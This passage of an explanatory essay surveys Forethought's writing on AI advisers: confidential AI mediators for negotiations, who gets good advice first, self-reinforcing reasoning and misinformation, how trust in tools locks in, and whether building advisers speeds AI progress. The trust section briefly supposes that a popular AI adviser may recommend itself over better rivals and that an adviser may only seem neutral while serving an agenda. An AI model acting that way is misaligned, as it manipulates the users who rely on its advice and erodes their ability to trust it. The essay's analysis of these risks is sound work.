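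More specific tools could help with such problems. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes an AI mediator that receives each side's secrets and proposes a deal without revealing them. If the minister would accept as little as 40% of the district and the enemy as little as 20%, the mediator could suggest a split that gives each at least that much. Each side would still sometimes gain by misleading the mediator, and Forethought says the security needed for high-stakes negotiations isn't possible yet. It also warns that such confidential tools could help companies fix prices or a small group plan a coup. The minister's cabinet rival could use one to assemble a secret majority. Forethought therefore wants to speed up only carefully chosen versions.

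### Who gets good advice first

Finnveden's argument depends on good advice reaching the people whose mistakes matter. He expects AI companies and governments to have a large advantage when the most powerful systems first appear, and wants opposition parties and other important groups to get similar help at about the same time so that they can check one another. But ambitious people have a reason to move faster. Leong points out that racing ahead brings resources, while responsible people need time to work out what to do. Restricting access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, would slow some reckless users, but would also let whoever controls access decide who becomes well informed.

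An early lead in reasoning may grow. Forethought argues in a 2026 essay that good reasoning tends to reinforce itself, because people with better tools and information can more easily recognise further improvements. Bad reasoning can reinforce itself too. For example, cults often separate members from relatives who might question the group. AI adds new feedback loops, since models learn from text that earlier models wrote, and early systems shape what users expect from later ones.

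Human effort has usually limited these effects. Keeping a population misinformed takes many willing helpers, and worse lies provoke more opposition. AI could do the helpers' work cheaply and change what people believe faster than institutions can respond. Forethought therefore thinks public understanding could become much better or much worse than it has ever been.

In the worse case, the same polluted information might confuse powerful people and everyone else. But Forethought also suggests that powerful people might keep good advice for themselves and leave everyone else with a distorted picture indefinitely. It isn't sure which is more likely. The second outcome would be bad even if most disasters came from errors, because the public could no longer notice its leaders' mistakes or resist their plans.

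Trust may become harder to secure than the tools themselves. In its essay on automated research, Forethought expects that anyone with enough computing power will eventually be able to build strong tools quickly. People will then have to decide which tools to trust, and their early choices may be hard to reverse. People trust tools that others use, so a widely used tool gains more trust and then more users. A popular adviser may also recommend itself over better rivals. Someone with an agenda could exploit this by offering an adviser that only seems neutral. A mediocre adviser could also become established before a better one exists.

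Forethought recommends tools that outsiders can audit, and suggests that organisations with good motives but little money focus on testing other people's advisers and publishing the results. A public record of forecasts that both governments could check would help the minister more than a slightly more accurate forecaster that only one of them trusted.

### Whether better advisers speed up AI in general

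Even if better advice prevents more harm than it causes, work on it might make dangerous AI arrive sooner. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt answer this worry in Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). They think some tools, such as those for automated negotiation, are so far from core AI research that they would hardly affect its speed. Such tools might speed up AI by attracting investment, but they might also draw talented people away from other AI work.

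Other tools, such as those that automate research, could noticeably speed up AI development. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt weigh this drawback against the benefit of having the tool earlier. Suppose getting an adviser a year sooner would reduce the chance of a disastrous war by three percentage points, but would also bring powerful AI forward by a month. If the lost month of preparation would have reduced the chance of disaster by one point, the adviser is still worth building. They also suggest investing in tools with weak commercial demand.

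Their reply is more convincing for tools that run on existing models, such as a mediator for the two governments, than for training that improves the models themselves. A reader of Goldhaber's follow-up asked whether good reasoning in fields with little data is possible without a large increase in general capability. If judgment and cunning can't be separated in training, it probably isn't, and developers would have to count faster AI progress as a drawback of much of the training that makes an adviser wiser.
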